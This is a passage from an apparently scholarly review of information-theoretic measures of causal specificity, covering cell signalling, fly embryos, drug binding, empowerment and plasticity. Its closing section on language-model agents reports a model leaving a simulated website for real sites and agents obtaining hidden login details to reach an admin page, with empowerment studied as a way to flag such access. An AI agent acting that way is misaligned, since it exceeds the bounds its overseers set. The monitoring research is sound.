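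They also investigated where the information was lost. TNF activates a second pathway, ending in the protein ATF-2, which had a capacity of 0.85 bits by itself. Their model predicted that measuring both responses would give 1.27 bits if the errors in the two pathways were independent. The actual figure was 1.05 bits, which suggests that much of the noise arises before the pathways separate. Averaging over cells increased the information more, to as much as 1.8 bits for groups of 14 cells.

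In 2014, Selimkhanov, Taylor and colleagues asked whether measuring cells at a single time point missed information (*Accurate information transmission through dynamic biochemical signaling networks*). They followed 910,121 live cells over time in experiments on three pathways and analysed the results with a nearest-neighbour method. Any one time point gave less than 1 bit of information, but the whole time course gave significantly more.

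Selimkhanov and colleagues attribute much of the variation in responses to differences between cells rather than random noise within each cell. A cell with an unusually large amount of some signalling protein will respond unusually, but in a regular way, at every time point. Several measurements of the same cell can therefore reveal both how responsive it is and what dose it received. In one of their simulations, the responses to two doses overlapped at both 9 and 24 minutes, but the two measurements together separated the doses completely. They add that cells may not use all the information in these time courses.

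Andrews and Brent (2025), in *Individual yeast cells signal at different levels but each with good precision*, reanalysed data on yeast cells exposed to one of five concentrations of a mating pheromone, with roughly 100 cells at each concentration. They attributed 91% of the variation in response to stable differences between cells, 8% to measurement error and only 1% to noise in signalling and gene expression. The capacity was 1.35 bits for a randomly chosen cell and more than 3 bits within an individual cell, enough to distinguish about eight concentrations. The within-cell figure is less direct because each cell received only one concentration, so Andrews and Brent had to use the population's average dose–response curve in place of each cell's own.

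*The ability to sense the environment is heterogeneously distributed in cell populations* (Goetz, Akl and Dixit, 2024) avoids this weakness by using data from an experiment that exposed the same human cells to successive doses of a growth factor called IGF. Treating all the cells as interchangeable gave a capacity of about 1 bit. Most individual cells had a higher capacity, and many came close to 2 bits, the most that an experiment with four doses can show. The best intervention distribution for the pooled cells was concentrated on the lowest and highest doses, as in the TNF experiment, but for individual cells it was close to uniform.

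This undermines the case for calling these pathways switches. A capacity of about 1 bit is how much an observer can learn about the dose from one reading of a randomly chosen cell, knowing nothing else about it. The preference for extreme doses can arise from pooling cells that differ, even when each cell responds to intermediate doses. The TNF experiment could not test whether this happened in its cells, because staining a cell kills it and allows only one reading.

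When a signal changes over time, the information it carries can be measured as a rate, such as bits per hour. In *The MAPK/ERK channel capacity exceeds 6 bit/hour*, Nałęcz-Jawecki, Gagliardi and colleagues (2023) engineered cells to respond to light, stimulated them with random sequences of pulses, and found that the pathway could carry at least 6 bits per hour. This rate applies to a long sequence of pulses, so it isn't comparable with the 0.92 bits for a single dose of TNF.

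### Positional information in fly embryos

Developmental biologists have made some of the most precise measurements of information in living things, but without intervening on the variable in question. The nuclei in an early fruit fly embryo all carry the same genes, and what each part becomes depends on its position. One of the first signs of this is that the protein levels of four "gap genes" vary from head to tail. In *Positional information, in bits*, Dubuis, Tkačik and colleagues (2012) stained 24 embryos of about the same age and measured these proteins along the middle 80% of each embryo's length.

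The level of one protein, Hunchback, gave 2.26 bits of information about position. The other three, Krüppel, Giant and Knirps, gave 1.95, 1.84 and 1.75 bits. If each gene were only on or off, none could give more than 1 bit. The intermediate levels must therefore be reproducible enough from embryo to embryo to indicate position. *Positional information, positional error, and read-out precision in morphogenesis* (2014) reports that the single-gene values from four independent experiments agreed within their margins of error.

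The four figures add up to 7.8 bits, but *Scale invariance in early embryonic development* reports that the genes together give only about 4.2. Much of the information the genes give about position overlaps, so bits from separate measurements can't simply be added.

Dubuis and colleagues calculated that the four levels together locate a cell to within about 1% of the embryo's length, and called this nearly enough to give every cell a unique identity. They counted about 58 nuclei in a row along the part they measured, so a unique identity would take 5.9 bits. The difference between 4.2 and 5.9 bits matters because neighbouring nuclei are only about 1.4% of the embryo's length apart. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, the best guess will pick the right nucleus only about half the time. It will usually be close, however, and later features, such as stripes of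 gene expression, are also accurate to about 1%.

These results do not measure causal specificity, because nobody set a cell's position or the level of a gap protein, and a high level of Hunchback does not cause a cell's position. Dubuis and colleagues emphasise that the number of bits means the same thing whatever mechanism produced the pattern. To measure how specifically Hunchback controls what a cell becomes, an experimenter would have to set the level of Hunchback in many cells and record what each cell becomes.

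Love (2020), in *Positional Information and the Measurement of Specificity*, uses this research to question how philosophers have approached specificity. Love argues that biologists who measure positional information ask whether the specificity they have measured explains the phenomenon they are studying, rather than comparing genes with other factors as philosophers have. The fly study fits this description well, since it mainly compares the precision that four genes provide with the precision of the body pattern. But the bits alone do not justify Love's description of the measured quantity as causal specificity, which also depends on other evidence that gap genes affect development.

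### Other background conditions

Differences between cells can make a precise response look noisy. In an extreme case, a background variable can hide a cause's effect completely, as each switch on the staircase can hide the effect of the other. An exclusive-or has the same problem. C and B are each 0 or 1, and E is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If B is a fair coin, C carries 0 bits of information about E on average, but 1 bit once B is known. More trials will not reveal C's effect unless the experimenter also records B.

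The measure to use here is conditional mutual information,

I(Ĉ;E|B) = Σ_b p(b) I(Ĉ;E|B = b),

which is the specificity of C at each value of B, averaged over those values. As Goetz and colleagues note for cells and doses, this average is never lower than the specificity with B unknown, provided that B is independent of the setting. Learning the background as well as the effect cannot, on average, leave a bystander knowing less about the setting.

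The proviso excludes background variables that C affects. For example, a radio's dial controls the station by changing the frequency of a circuit. If we hold that frequency fixed, turning the dial doesn't change the station, so the conditional information is zero even though the dial is a cause of which station plays.

An average over backgrounds can also hide opposite changes. Cheong and colleagues compared normal cells with cells that lacked A20, a protein that inhibits the TNF receptor. The cells with A20 carried more information about the dose at 30 minutes but less at four hours, because by then A20 had reduced the range of the response more than the noise.

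Bourrat (2021), in *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally*, distinguishes whether a causal relation stays the same when the cause changes (invariance) from whether it stays the same when the background changes (stability). For example, a strong spring stretches in proportion to the force on it over a wider range of forces than a fragile one, so its behaviour is more invariant. Bourrat provides formal measures only for invariance and refers readers to Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz for stability.

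His main measure of invariance starts with the divergence D(ĉ), the contribution of a single setting to the mutual information. He takes the standard deviation of D(ĉ) across settings, takes the standard deviation of the corresponding contributions across effects, and averages the two. A score of zero means that all settings contribute equally and so do all effects.

He imagines two genes for hair type, each with six equally common variants. The first gene has two variants for each of three hair types. Its specificity is 1.58 bits, and it scores zero on his measure, which makes it maximally invariant. The second has one variant for straight hair, two for wavy, two for curly and one for kinky. Its specificity is higher, at 1.92 bits, but its variants contribute unequally. His formula gives it 0.47 bits, although the paper prints 0.91. By this definition, one cause can have a wider range of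 influence than another and still be less invariant.

The score also depends on the intervention distribution. A switch that always works scores zero if people use its two positions equally often, but 0.95 bits if they leave it on 90% of the time. Bourrat's second measure corrects for this by first dividing the information for each pair of setting and effect by −log₂ of the pair's probability. The switch then scores zero however often it is on.

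Neither measure considers the order of the values. Bourrat imagines that the size of the place where people live, from hamlet to metropolis, completely determines which of five levels of happiness they report. There are 120 ways to match five sizes one-to-one with five levels, and all score zero on both measures if the sizes are equally common. But happiness rises steadily with size in some of these matchings and jumps up and down without any pattern in others. The measures capture how evenly a cause's information is spread over its settings, which is only part of what people mean by a relation that stays the same.

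Bourrat illustrates stability with two genetic conditions. The mutation behind malignant hyperthermia causes fever and muscle rigidity only under general anaesthesia. The abnormality on chromosome 4 behind Huntington's causes the disease in nearly all environments where a person can live. The relation between gene and illness is therefore much more stable for Huntington's.

One way to express this in bits is I(B;E|Ĉ), the information that the background carries about the effect once someone has set the cause. It is zero only if the cause has the same results in every background that occurs. The table shows simplified versions of both conditions, in which the mutation always causes illness when the background allows it. Each value of C and B has a probability of one-half.

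| Relation | Specificity of C when B = 0 | Specificity of C when B = 1 | Specificity of C with B unknown | Information from B once C is set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in every background, as in Huntington's | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Effect only when B = 1, as in malignant hyperthermia | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.31 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Exclusive-or | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The exclusive-or is the least stable of the three because changing B reverses C's effect, even though its specificity is the same in both backgrounds. Equal specificity across backgrounds is evidence of stability only if the mapping is also the same.

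A relation can also look stable because the background that changes it is rare. If anaesthesia is present in one case in a thousand rather than in half of them, the background's information in the hyperthermia row falls from 0.5 bits to 0.006. The relation then seems almost as stable as the one for Huntington's, but only because the mutation rarely has an effect. An anaesthetist needs the figure for patients under anaesthesia, which is still 1 bit, so researchers should report the specificity and the mapping for each background separately.

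## When a switch-like cause is the better one to single out

A switch that floods a valley or leaves it dry has 1 bit of specificity if it works every time. A dimmer that gives a lamp eight distinct levels of brightness has 3 bits, but few people would think the dimmer matters more. When the outcomes are treated only as distinct states, interventional mutual information depends on how many of them the cause can select, not on how much they differ. Living things also have switches with large effects. Calcott notes that the presence of a single protein can trigger the formation of an entire body part.

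The size of an effect counts towards specificity when it helps to tell outcomes apart. Suppose a switch changes the average of some noisy measurement, and the readings in each position follow a bell curve. If the operator uses both positions equally often, the switch has about 0.16 bits of specificity when the two averages are one standard deviation apart, and 0.91 bits when they are four apart. At eight standard deviations, the readings almost never overlap and the switch has practically its full 1 bit, so making the effect larger adds almost nothing.

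### Measures that register size

Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, defines the efficacy of a cause as the level of the effect with the cause minus the level of the effect at some baseline, while background conditions stay the same. The average of this difference over many cases is the average causal effect. Biologists more often use the analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a population among different causes.

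Northcott compares the two approaches with an invented farmer who can choose among three strains of corn and three fertilisers. Each step up to a better strain adds 5 cm to the height of the plants, and each step up to a better fertiliser adds 30 cm. The nine combinations give nine different heights, from 75 to 145 cm. If all nine are equally common, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Question it answers | Strain | Fertiliser |
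|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of replacing the worst option with the best | How far would this change move the outcome? | 10 cm | 60 cm |
| Share of variance | How much of the variation in this population comes from this cause? | 2.7% | 97.3% |
| Interventional mutual information | How finely does this cause select among the outcomes? | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |

The shares come from Northcott's sums of squared differences from the mean, which are 150 for strain and 5,400 for fertiliser. The bits are equal because all nine heights are different, so knowing either the strain or the fertiliser narrows nine possible heights to three. A farmer who wants taller plants would gain more from better fertiliser than from a better strain, and the bits don't reflect that difference.

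Recording the heights more coarsely would make the bits also reflect size. If the farmer sorts the plants into short, medium and tall, with boundaries at 95 and 125 cm, the fertiliser still has 1.58 bits but the strain has none.

Shares of variance depend heavily on which options the population contains. Suppose the three fertilisers were so similar that each step added only 2 cm. The strain's share would rise from 2.7% to 86%, though its effect on any plant would not change. Northcott therefore thinks analysis of variance is a poor measure of how strong a cause is.

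However, efficacy has to be relative to a baseline. Northcott imagines that Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead while Watson stands by, ready to fire if Holmes doesn't. Holmes's shot made all the difference compared with nobody shooting, but none compared with Watson shooting. Anyone who reports the size of an effect therefore needs to say what the alternative was.

### When biologists want a gene off

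The argument for preferring specific causes is that they offer more control. Baxter (2019), in *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate*, explains that a cause with many settings gives more opportunities to manipulate the effect and answers more questions about what would have happened otherwise. But Baxter adds that biologists are justified in singling out a cause only if some property sets it apart from the other causes and they recognise that property as relevant to what they are studying.

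Specificity often fails the second condition. To find out what a gene does, biologists commonly disable it and look for what goes wrong. Baxter argues in *When Causal Specificity Is Too Much of a Good Thing* that causal specificity is not relevant to explanations from these loss-of-function studies, even though many gene-centred explanations come from them. The experimenter needs only a switch-like cause to compare an organism in which the gene works with one in which it doesn't.

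Finer control can be a disadvantage. Suppose a trait develops normally as long as a gene is at least 20% as active as usual. An experimenter who reduced the gene's activity to 30% would see no change and might conclude that the gene doesn't affect the trait. If the experimenter could set the activity to 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, only the lowest two of the eleven settings would disrupt the trait. With all settings equally likely, the gene's activity would have 0.68 bits of specificity for the trait, compared with 1 bit if the experimenter could only turn the gene fully on or off, with equal probability.

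Still, Farrell (2023) notes in *Causal selection in context* that genetic research relies on "knockdown" experiments, which adjust a gene's expression by degrees, as well as "knockouts", which stop it completely. A knockdown is useful when an organism can't survive without the gene, or when the question is how the trait changes with the amount of gene product. So loss-of-function studies show that specificity is irrelevant to some explanations, but they don't show that switches are better in general.

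Baxter also defends fine-grained control that is artificial. Weber had excluded changes to tRNA because no natural process would cause them. But in 2000 Peter Schultz's laboratory published a technique that uses an engineered tRNA to add amino acids of the researchers' choice to a protein. Baxter argues that biologists learn from such interventions, so considering only the biologically normal range misdescribes what they find relevant. This is a good objection, although the technique falls well short of Weber's imagined scenario, in which the genetic code changes after every amino acid.

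### A drug that acts on one target

An experiment that disables a gene also has to leave other genes unaffected, or researchers can't tell which one caused the result. This requirement is closer to the biochemist's sense of "specificity", in which a molecule acts on one partner and not on others. Lean (2020), in *Binding Specificity and Causal Selection in Drug Design*, calls this binding specificity and argues that philosophers should give it at least as much attention as fine-grained control.

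Lean starts with affinity, or how strongly two molecules bind. The usual measure is the dissociation constant, the drug concentration at which half of a protein's molecules have the drug attached, so a lower constant means stronger binding. Binding specificity is relative affinity, or how strongly the drug binds to its target compared with the "decoys" it should avoid.

Suppose a drug has a dissociation constant of 1 nanomolar for its target and 1,000 nanomolar for a decoy. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, it occupies 91% of the target and 1% of the decoy. A second drug with a constant of 0.1 nanomolar for both would occupy 99% of each at that concentration, so it would have a higher affinity for the target but no specificity for it. Dose matters too, because at 1,000 nanomolar the first drug would occupy half of the decoy.

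Drug designers sometimes select only for affinity and hope that specificity will follow, since a molecule that fits its target more closely often fits other proteins less well. Lean reports that this works in some cases and fails in others. In one experiment, molecules selected for binding more tightly to GTP, a small molecule found in all cells, were no more specific for GTP over chemically similar molecules.

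Binding specificity does not guarantee fine control, and Lean points out that many switch-like relations in cells depend on highly specific binding. Binding specificity still matters to causal research because it makes a drug a better intervention. If the drug affects only its target, any change in the outcome must have come through that target. An unspecific drug could affect the outcome by another route, which would violate one of the conditions for an intervention.

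In the conference abstract *The "Other" Specificity*, Lean describes binding specificity as "almost certainly far more important" for studying biological processes at the molecular scale. Lean does not think, however, that philosophers were wrong to study fine-grained control in the dispute about genes.

### Explanation by control

Ross (2026), in *Causal Explanation in Biology*, proposes that biologists choose the causes that give the right kind of control over what they want to explain, even if those aren't the most specific causes. The first step is to state the outcome and its alternative, such as a patient having measles rather than not having it. Ross then sets three standards for the cause.

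The first is minimal control, which requires that some intervention on the cause would change the outcome in question. This excludes oxygen as an explanation of measles, because the question is why a living patient has measles rather than being free of it, and removing oxygen would kill the patient.

The second standard is ideal control, which is strong, stable and fast. A strong cause makes its effect much more probable, a stable one works across many backgrounds, and a fast one acts within the relevant period. A diet without vitamin C does well on all three because it almost always leads to scurvy soon enough to matter, whatever a person's genes, climate or exercise habits. An unhealthy diet is a weaker cause of heart disease, so explanations of heart disease usually also cite genes and exercise.

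The third standard is more control, which comes from adding the steps between a cause and its effect, since we can intervene on those steps too. The measles vaccine, for example, acts on the immune system rather than reducing exposure to the virus.

Ross's list of ideal kinds of control doesn't include specificity, though Ross says the list is not exhaustive. The omission makes sense for diseases that are either present or absent. Vitamin C intake can take many values, but its specificity for whether a person has scurvy can't exceed 1 bit, because there are only two outcomes. When several causes each fully determine such an outcome, specificity therefore can't be used to identify the most useful one, but stability and speed can.

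A cause's strength affects how many bits of specificity it has. Suppose a poor diet raised the risk of a disease from 10% to 30%. If half of people ate poorly, diet would have only 0.05 bits of specificity for whether a person has the disease. A weak cause of a yes-or-no outcome thus has low specificity, but so does a strong cause that rarely varies.

### Did genetics make specificity look important?

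Ross holds, as some earlier work does, that scientists' interests determine what kind of control they want, and the facts then determine which causes provide it. Farrell objects that researchers also choose their aims according to the causes they already know how to study. Geneticists had good tools for manipulating DNA, so they asked questions those tools could answer, and their success encouraged more questions of the same kind.

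Philosophers then examined successful explanations in biology to find out what made a cause worth citing. Many of these explanations came from genetics, so Farrell thinks the sample was biased towards the kinds of control that genetic tools provide. In an earlier version of the paper, Farrell argues more bluntly that the success of genetics explains why specificity became a prominent criterion for selecting causes, and that specificity does not explain that success.

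Farrell uses several examples to argue that genes are not always the most specific causes, and that biologists do not always select the most specific cause. Huntington's is a textbook genetic disease, but both the mutation and the disease are either present or absent. In phenylketonuria (PKU), a faulty gene prevents the body from breaking down phenylalanine, an amino acid in food. The severity of the symptoms varies finely with how much phenylalanine a person eats, and much less regularly with the person's particular mutation. Diet is therefore the more specific cause of severity, yet biologists treat PKU as a genetic disease.

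In both examples, the cause to single out depends on what someone wants to explain. The Huntington's mutation is a repeated stretch of DNA, and longer repeats tend to bring on the disease earlier, so the gene has some fine-grained influence on the age of onset. With PKU, nearly everyone eats phenylalanine but few people become ill, so the gene is the natural explanation for why one person has the disease and another doesn't. Diet better explains why one patient is more severely affected than another, and doctors treat PKU mainly by restricting the patient's diet. Calling PKU genetic may only reflect an interest in who gets the disease.

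In another of Farrell's examples, the ecologists Nancy Schoeppner and Rick Relyea exposed wood frog tadpoles to gradually increasing danger from predators by varying the number of predators and how much prey the predators ate. The tadpoles' bodies changed in correspondingly small steps, so the danger was a specific cause that didn't involve differences in DNA. This supports Farrell's claim that genes are not the only specific causes. But it also suggests that biologists can value fine-grained control without being influenced by genetic tools, which weakens the case that its importance is a product of a biased sample.

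The historical argument is plausible, but Farrell does not measure the bias. The argument's main support is Helen Longino's finding that researchers who study human behaviour mostly take up questions from others who share their methods. A direct test would compare how often specific causes appear in explanations from fields that use genetic tools and from fields that don't.

### Choosing among outcomes or securing one

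Woodward and Waters can accept most of these examples. Woodward never claimed that the most specific cause is always the best explanation, and Waters used specificity only as a second criterion. Baxter argues that some critics have mistaken Waters's main example, DNA, for a claim about all of biology. Ross (2025), in *Explanation in Biology*, treats specificity, stability and strength as separate ways in which causes differ. On this view, a switch-like cause that biologists rightly single out isn't a counterexample, because a cause can matter for its stability or strength even when it isn't specific.

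This reply succeeds, but it means that specificity alone can't explain why biologists prefer some causes to others. Waters had suggested that specificity helps to explain why so much research concentrates on DNA, and Farrell's examples do count against relying on it for that. Something else has to determine which property matters in a given case, and for Ross it is the kind of control scientists want. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, proposes a trade-off between abstraction and stability, neither of which requires a cause to have many settings.

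Which kind of cause is more useful depends on whether someone needs to select among many outcomes or secure one. People keeping a valley dry need a floodgate that stays shut, and a choice of eight water depths would not help them. A doctor adjusting a patient's blood pressure needs a range of doses. Operating a switch repeatedly can sometimes serve both purposes, as when a thermostat holds a room at a chosen temperature by turning a heater on and off.

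Suppose a listener is choosing between two radios. One has a single button that always brings in the news. The other has a loose eight-station dial that brings in the chosen station half the time. The dial has 1.5 bits of specificity and the button has at most 1. A listener who wants all eight stations equally often gets the right one half the time with the dial, but only one time in eight with the button. But for someone who wants only the news, the button works every time and the dial works half the time. If every miss is equally annoying, the button is the better buy for anyone who wants the news more than half the time.

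## Measuring how much control a system's actions give it

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment for systems that act repeatedly, like a radio listener who turns the dial, hears the result and turns it again. The cause is a sequence of the system's actions, and the effect is the system's own later situation. Researchers usually call the system an agent, and it may be an animal, a robot or a computer program.

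Suppose an agent takes n actions, A₁ to Aₙ, and then makes an observation, Oₙ. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, write Klyubin's definition as

empowerment = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ), over all choices of p(a₁, …, aₙ).

Empowerment is a channel capacity in which each whole sequence of actions counts as one setting of the cause. It is therefore the specificity of an agent's actions under the intervention distribution that maximises that specificity. *Empowerment* (2013) also interprets it causally, as the Shannon capacity of the channel from what an agent does to what it perceives.

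### An agent on a grid

Suppose an agent on a square grid can step up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. It always knows which square it is on, and nothing happens by chance. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out that in such cases empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor states the actions can produce. In the open, one action can put the agent on any of five squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so the agent can reach only three squares and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

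Two steps in the open allow 25 sequences of actions but only 13 final squares, which gives log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. An agent that chose all 25 sequences equally often would get only 3.54 bits, because five of them lead back to the starting square. With more steps, more sequences end on the same square. Ten steps can reach 221 squares, or 7.8 bits, although ten choices among five actions amount to 23.2 bits.

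Empowerment also depends on the agent's sensors. If the agent could detect only whether it was next to a wall, its one-step empowerment in the middle of a large grid would be zero, even though it could still move. Klyubin and colleagues intended this because they wanted to measure the influence an agent "has and perceives".

Some researchers use empowerment as a reward for agents that have no other. A program that always moved towards higher one-step empowerment would leave the corner for the open part of the grid. The squares there all have the same one-step empowerment, so the measure would no longer guide its moves.

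### Finding the best distribution

When chance affects the outcome, counting squares is not enough. The usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with any set of probabilities for the actions and improves them in rounds. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes the steps, which in bits are as follows:

1. Give every action (or sequence of actions) the same probability.
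2. For each action, calculate the divergence D(a) between the outcomes it produces and the outcomes overall. This is the same quantity that measures how much a single setting contributes to specificity.
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power D(a).
4. Divide all the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the mutual information stops rising.

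A large divergence means that an action leads to outcomes that are rare overall. Choosing that action more often makes the outcomes more even, which raises the information.

In the corner of the grid, three of the five actions leave the agent where it is. If all five actions are equally likely, the agent stays put three-fifths of the time and reaches each neighbouring square one-fifth of the time, which gives 1.37 bits. The divergence is log₂ (5/3) for each of the three actions that leave it in place and log₂ 5 for each of the two moves, so step 3 multiplies their probabilities by 5/3 and 5. After step 4, the three actions that leave it in place have a probability of 1/9 each and the two moves 1/3 each. All three squares are now equally likely, so one round reaches the capacity of 1.58 bits.

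Noise usually makes the search longer. For the lamp whose switch has a third position that works at random, the divergence is 1 bit for each reliable position and 0 for the random one, so each round halves the random position's probability relative to the others. The information rises from 0.67 bits to 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94 over the first three rounds, and it approaches 1 bit as the rounds continue.

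The list of sequences can also become too long to process. Five actions over ten steps give nearly 10 million sequences. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* describes a way to shorten the list by keeping only the sequences that contribute most and building longer ones from them.

### Using a switch more than once

The 1-bit limit on a two-position switch applies to a single setting. Repeated use can give much more control in total, depending on whether earlier settings have lasting effects.

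Suppose an operator sets a switch once a minute. If the switch controls a lamp and only the lamp's final state matters, the last setting alone determines the outcome, so total control stays at 1 bit. If the switch instead opens a tap that adds a litre to a tank during each minute it is open, n settings can produce n + 1 different levels. If the outcome is the lamp's whole pattern of light and dark, n settings can produce 2ⁿ patterns, or n bits.

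| Times the operator sets the switch | Final state of the lamp | Final level of the tank | Whole pattern of light and dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 3 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| 7 | 1 bit | 3 bits | 7 bits |
| 15 | 1 bit | 4 bits | 15 bits |

Seven minutes at the tap therefore give as much control over the water level as one turn of a reliable eight-position dial gives over the station. Whether a cause is switch-like depends on how long the operator has and which effect we measure. Repetition also increases the control a dial gives, since seven turns give 21 bits if someone records every station. But a switch that an operator can set four times a second gives more bits per second than an eight-position dial that takes a second to turn.

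### Actions that respond to observations

In Klyubin's definition, the agent chooses the whole sequence of actions in advance. Most agents instead adjust their actions to what they observe. Ordinary mutual information is then a misleading measure of control because it includes the influence of observations on actions as well as the influence of actions on observations.

Suppose a light turns red or green at random every second, and a child holds up a card matching the colour the light showed one second earlier. Over ten seconds, the cards and the light's colours share 9 bits of mutual information, but the cards have no effect on the light.

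Directed information separates the two directions. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace the idea to Hans Marko's work in the 1960s on communication that runs both ways, which Marko applied to the behaviour of two monkeys. James Massey gave it its present form in 1990:

I(A → O) = Σᵢ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁).

For each step, directed information is the information that the actions so far give about the current observation, beyond what earlier observations gave. The cards add nothing to what the earlier lights reveal, so the directed information from cards to lights is zero. From lights to cards, it is 9 bits. The conservation law states that the directed information from actions to observations and from observations to actions adds up to the ordinary mutual information, provided that the second counts only observations made before each action.

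Directed information accounts for the order of events, but that alone does not make it a causal measure. Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, showed that the probabilities engineers use to study channels with feedback are the same as those given by Pearl's interventions, if the variables have a causal order and independent sources of noise. A hidden common cause violates that condition. If a timer prompted the child to raise the green card and also turned the light green a moment later, the directed information from cards to lights would be positive even though the cards had no effect on the lights.

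In 2011 Philippe Capdepuy redefined empowerment as the largest directed information an agent could achieve by any way of responding to its observations. Abel and colleagues extended this to any chosen periods of action and observation. They claim their version matches Klyubin's when the agent ignores what it observes, but their proof replaces the final observation with the whole sequence of observations. On the open grid, two steps give 3.70 bits for the final square but 4.64 bits for the path, so the versions can differ even without feedback.

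### Plasticity, the mirror of empowerment

Abel and colleagues use directed information in the other direction to measure how far observations shape an agent's actions, which they call plasticity:

plasticity = max I(O → A), over a chosen set of environments.

If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's actions are Bob's observations. The information that flows from her actions to his is both her empowerment and his plasticity. In general, an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment over it. This follows from the definitions, because an environment is an agent with actions and observations swapped.

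Their second result is a trade-off, and it follows from the conservation law. For one agent in one environment over the same n steps, empowerment and plasticity add up to the mutual information between actions and observations. That total cannot exceed the entropy of either sequence, so

empowerment + plasticity ≤ n × log₂ (number of possible actions or observations, whichever is smaller).

The published bound calculates the number of steps as the last step minus the first, which is one less than n. The bound would then be zero for a single press of a working switch, but that press has 1 bit of empowerment, so the number of steps should be n.

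Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light goes on and off at random, so the mouse can only respond to the light. The lever's control over the light increases from room to room until, at the other end, it is complete. If a lever determined the light half the time and a coin toss determined it the other half, the mouse could control the light by at most 0.19 bits per step. If the mouse used all of that control, the light could influence the mouse by at most 0.81 bits per step.

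The trade-off applies within one period of interaction and does not limit an agent's overall capabilities. The same mouse could respond fully to the light in one room and control it fully in another. The bound is only an upper limit, since a mouse that ignored both the light and the lever would have no plasticity and no empowerment.

An agent can score zero for plasticity even if it would respond to almost anything. Abel and colleagues show that plasticity is zero in every deterministic environment, because the agent's past actions already determine everything it observes. Taking the maximum plasticity over several environments avoids the problem if some of them are unpredictable.

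In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) wrote a program that seeks plasticity and tested it in small simulated worlds. In a world with two states and two actions, it reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. Its actions could still affect that world, but it always took the same action in a given state, so knowing the action added no information to knowing the state. In a larger world, the program could cross a bridge to a room where it could move freely or to one where every move took it to a random square. It chose the random room, which gave it more unpredictable observations to respond to.

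### Estimates for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as clicking a link or calling a software tool. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner proposed evaluating such agents by their empowerment, without writing a goal for every test.

"Effective empowerment" is the average information that an action gives about a later state once the current state is known. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. The measure uses the actions the agent actually takes, while Klyubin's uses the distribution of actions that would maximize this information.

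The calculation is difficult for text because many sentences can describe the same state. The method, called EELMA, first converts recorded observations and actions into lists of numbers that capture their meaning. It then trains neural networks to pick out the true later observation from among observations drawn at random from other recordings. The networks produce two scores, one based only on the current observation and one that also uses the action. The average difference between these scores estimates how much information the action gives about the later observation.

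Song and colleagues tested EELMA on text versions of a grid and of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods, where they could also calculate empowerment directly. EELMA's estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct values. When the researchers varied the wording of the grid descriptions, its typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits when each sentence was counted as a separate state. Empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits on the puzzle when agents couldn't reason in writing before acting.

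The harder tests used WebArena, a set of simulated websites, with four models that newer ones have since replaced. Empowerment correlated strongly with performance on three of the four types of site, at 0.83 to 0.94, but not on the shopping site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures, such as the number of different states an agent visited, reached at most 0.16.

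Performance here meant discounted reward, which gives less credit for success after more steps. The results for three of the models on the Reddit site show how much this matters:

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 17% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |

The model that completed the most tasks had the lowest empowerment of the three. It took more steps to succeed than GPT-4o, and the empowerment estimate gives more weight to the near future. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect how quickly an agent acts rather than how much it can do.

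On τ-bench, a customer-service test with software tools, ranking three sizes of one model by empowerment gave the same order as ranking them by performance on airline tasks. On retail tasks, which the models nearly always failed, the order reversed. The smaller models invented invalid commands, and the many different error messages these produced raised their empowerment. Similarly, on the Reddit site, a fourth model, Qwen2.5, left the simulated site for real websites in 40% of its attempts. It did control which pages it reached, but those pages were no use for the task.

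Song and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect empowerment to be linked to performance. Their result, adapted from Myers and colleagues (2024), is that higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum average reward if, among other conditions, goals are spread evenly over all possible states. Real tasks aren't spread evenly, because some states, such as a shopping assistant receiving an error message, aren't goals that users set. The estimates are therefore better evidence of how much an agent's actions affect its surroundings than of how well it performs.

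They may be more useful for noticing when an agent gains access to something. In one test, an agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could use an administration page. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones, although the agent received no reward for logging in. True empowerment can't be negative, so the −0.09 is an approximation error. Still, the difference shows that the method can flag when an agent gains new options, without a list of what to look for.

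### What an agent could do and what it tries to do

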